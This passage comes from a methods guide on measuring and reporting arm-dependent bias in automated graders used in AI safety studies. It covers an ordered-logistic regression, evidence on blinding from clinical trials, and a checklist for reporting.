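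The tipping points can be compared with the result of the label test, in which true labels widened the difference between the arms by 4.5 points in this example. If the grader had been unblinded, the labels alone could have determined whether the result was significant.

### A regression for graders and arms

Turning scores into flags discards information, since a 6 and a 1 both count as harmless. The UK AI Security Institute has published a regression framework that uses the full scale. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, designed it to evaluate models and their graders in the same analysis, with human and automated graders side by side. In their version, one variable records which model wrote each answer. With the arm in its place, the regression is

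score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂·arm + β₃(grader, arm)

Here φ is a position on a hidden, continuous scale of harmfulness, and the cutpoints c divide that scale into the ten scores. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the model copes better with the limits of a rating scale than a comparison of averages does. The probability of a score of j or lower follows from

logit P(score ≤ j) = c_j − φ

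The term β₁ measures how severe each grader is, which affects both arms equally. The arm is +1 for fine-tuned and −1 for baseline, so β₂ is half the difference between the arms. The interaction β₃ has a separate value for every pairing of a grader with an arm, and it reveals arm-dependent error. If G is the automated grader and H the human raters, the bias is

[β₃(G, fine-tuned) − β₃(G, baseline)] − [β₃(H, fine-tuned) − β₃(H, baseline)]

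A positive value means that the difference between the arms is larger in the automated grades than in the human ones. Because both models answered the same 200 questions, the team should also add a term for the question, as Dubois and colleagues do for test items. The human sample also needs weights because it includes every flagged transcript but only 50 unflagged ones per arm. Each unflagged transcript should count about 3.3 times in the fine-tuned arm and 3.7 times in the baseline arm.

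In a simple version with flags instead of scores, the odds ratio between the arms is 2.355 by the grader's verdicts and 2.041 by the weighted human verdicts. The first divided by the second is 1.15, a ratio of odds ratios like those in the clinical reviews, and its logarithm is 0.14. So the grader seems to exaggerate the harm slightly.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating an effect as negligible if its whole interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 on this scale. A shift of 0.18 would raise a rate of 8% to 9.4%. The estimate of 0.14 falls within the range, but its interval would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, so the team cannot call the grader unbiased. Showing that it is unbiased would take far more human ratings than most small teams can collect.

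*Skewed Score* provides a framework and open-source code for measuring arm-dependent bias. All its examples use simulated data, so it provides no evidence yet of how large the bias usually is.

### What to report

Reports of clinical trials often leave out whether the assessors were blinded. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed the large trials that four leading journals published in 2010. In 125 of these, some of the people involved knew which treatment was given, and someone had to assess the outcome. Of those 125 trials, 26% reported blinded assessment, 22% reported unblinded assessment, and 51% gave no information.

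Independent assessors, who had no other contact with the patients, were blinded in 71% of the trials that relied on them, compared with 24% for doctors and carers. But only 17% of the 125 trials relied on independent assessors alone. An automated grader is always independent in this sense, so AI researchers have less excuse for leaving it unblinded.

Researchers rarely report whether blinding held up. In a sample of 300 reports of blinded trials cited in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, only 8% discussed the risk of unblinding. Reporting guidelines may be helping. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that journals which endorse the CONSORT checklist publish more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, although better journals may be more likely to endorse it. The current checklist has 30 items, including who was blinded and how.

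A person should judge the risk of bias from the finished report. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten language models on the questions in the RoB 2 tool. The best model nearly always recognised which questions applied but followed the tool's logic from start to finish in only 45% of cases, though newer models may do better.

For a safety study with an automated grader, a short report could contain:

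- The grader's exact model version, settings and full prompt, with each item in the prompt classed as evidence or cue.
- Who knew the arms, including human raters and analysts, and how the team hid them from everyone else.
- The decisions made before scoring, and any later changes with the reasons for them.
- The number of transcripts discarded from each arm.
- Flags in each arm before and after the grader saw reference material.
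- Flags in each arm with no labels, placebo labels, true labels and flipped labels, and in a repeated run.
- How often the grader followed a wrong answer key, by arm.
- Human verdicts by arm, with the number of false alarms and missed cases.
- The full table of arm guesses, for all transcripts and for unflagged ones.
- The grader error that would erase the result, next to the error that the human ratings found.
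- Where other researchers can get the transcripts and scores.
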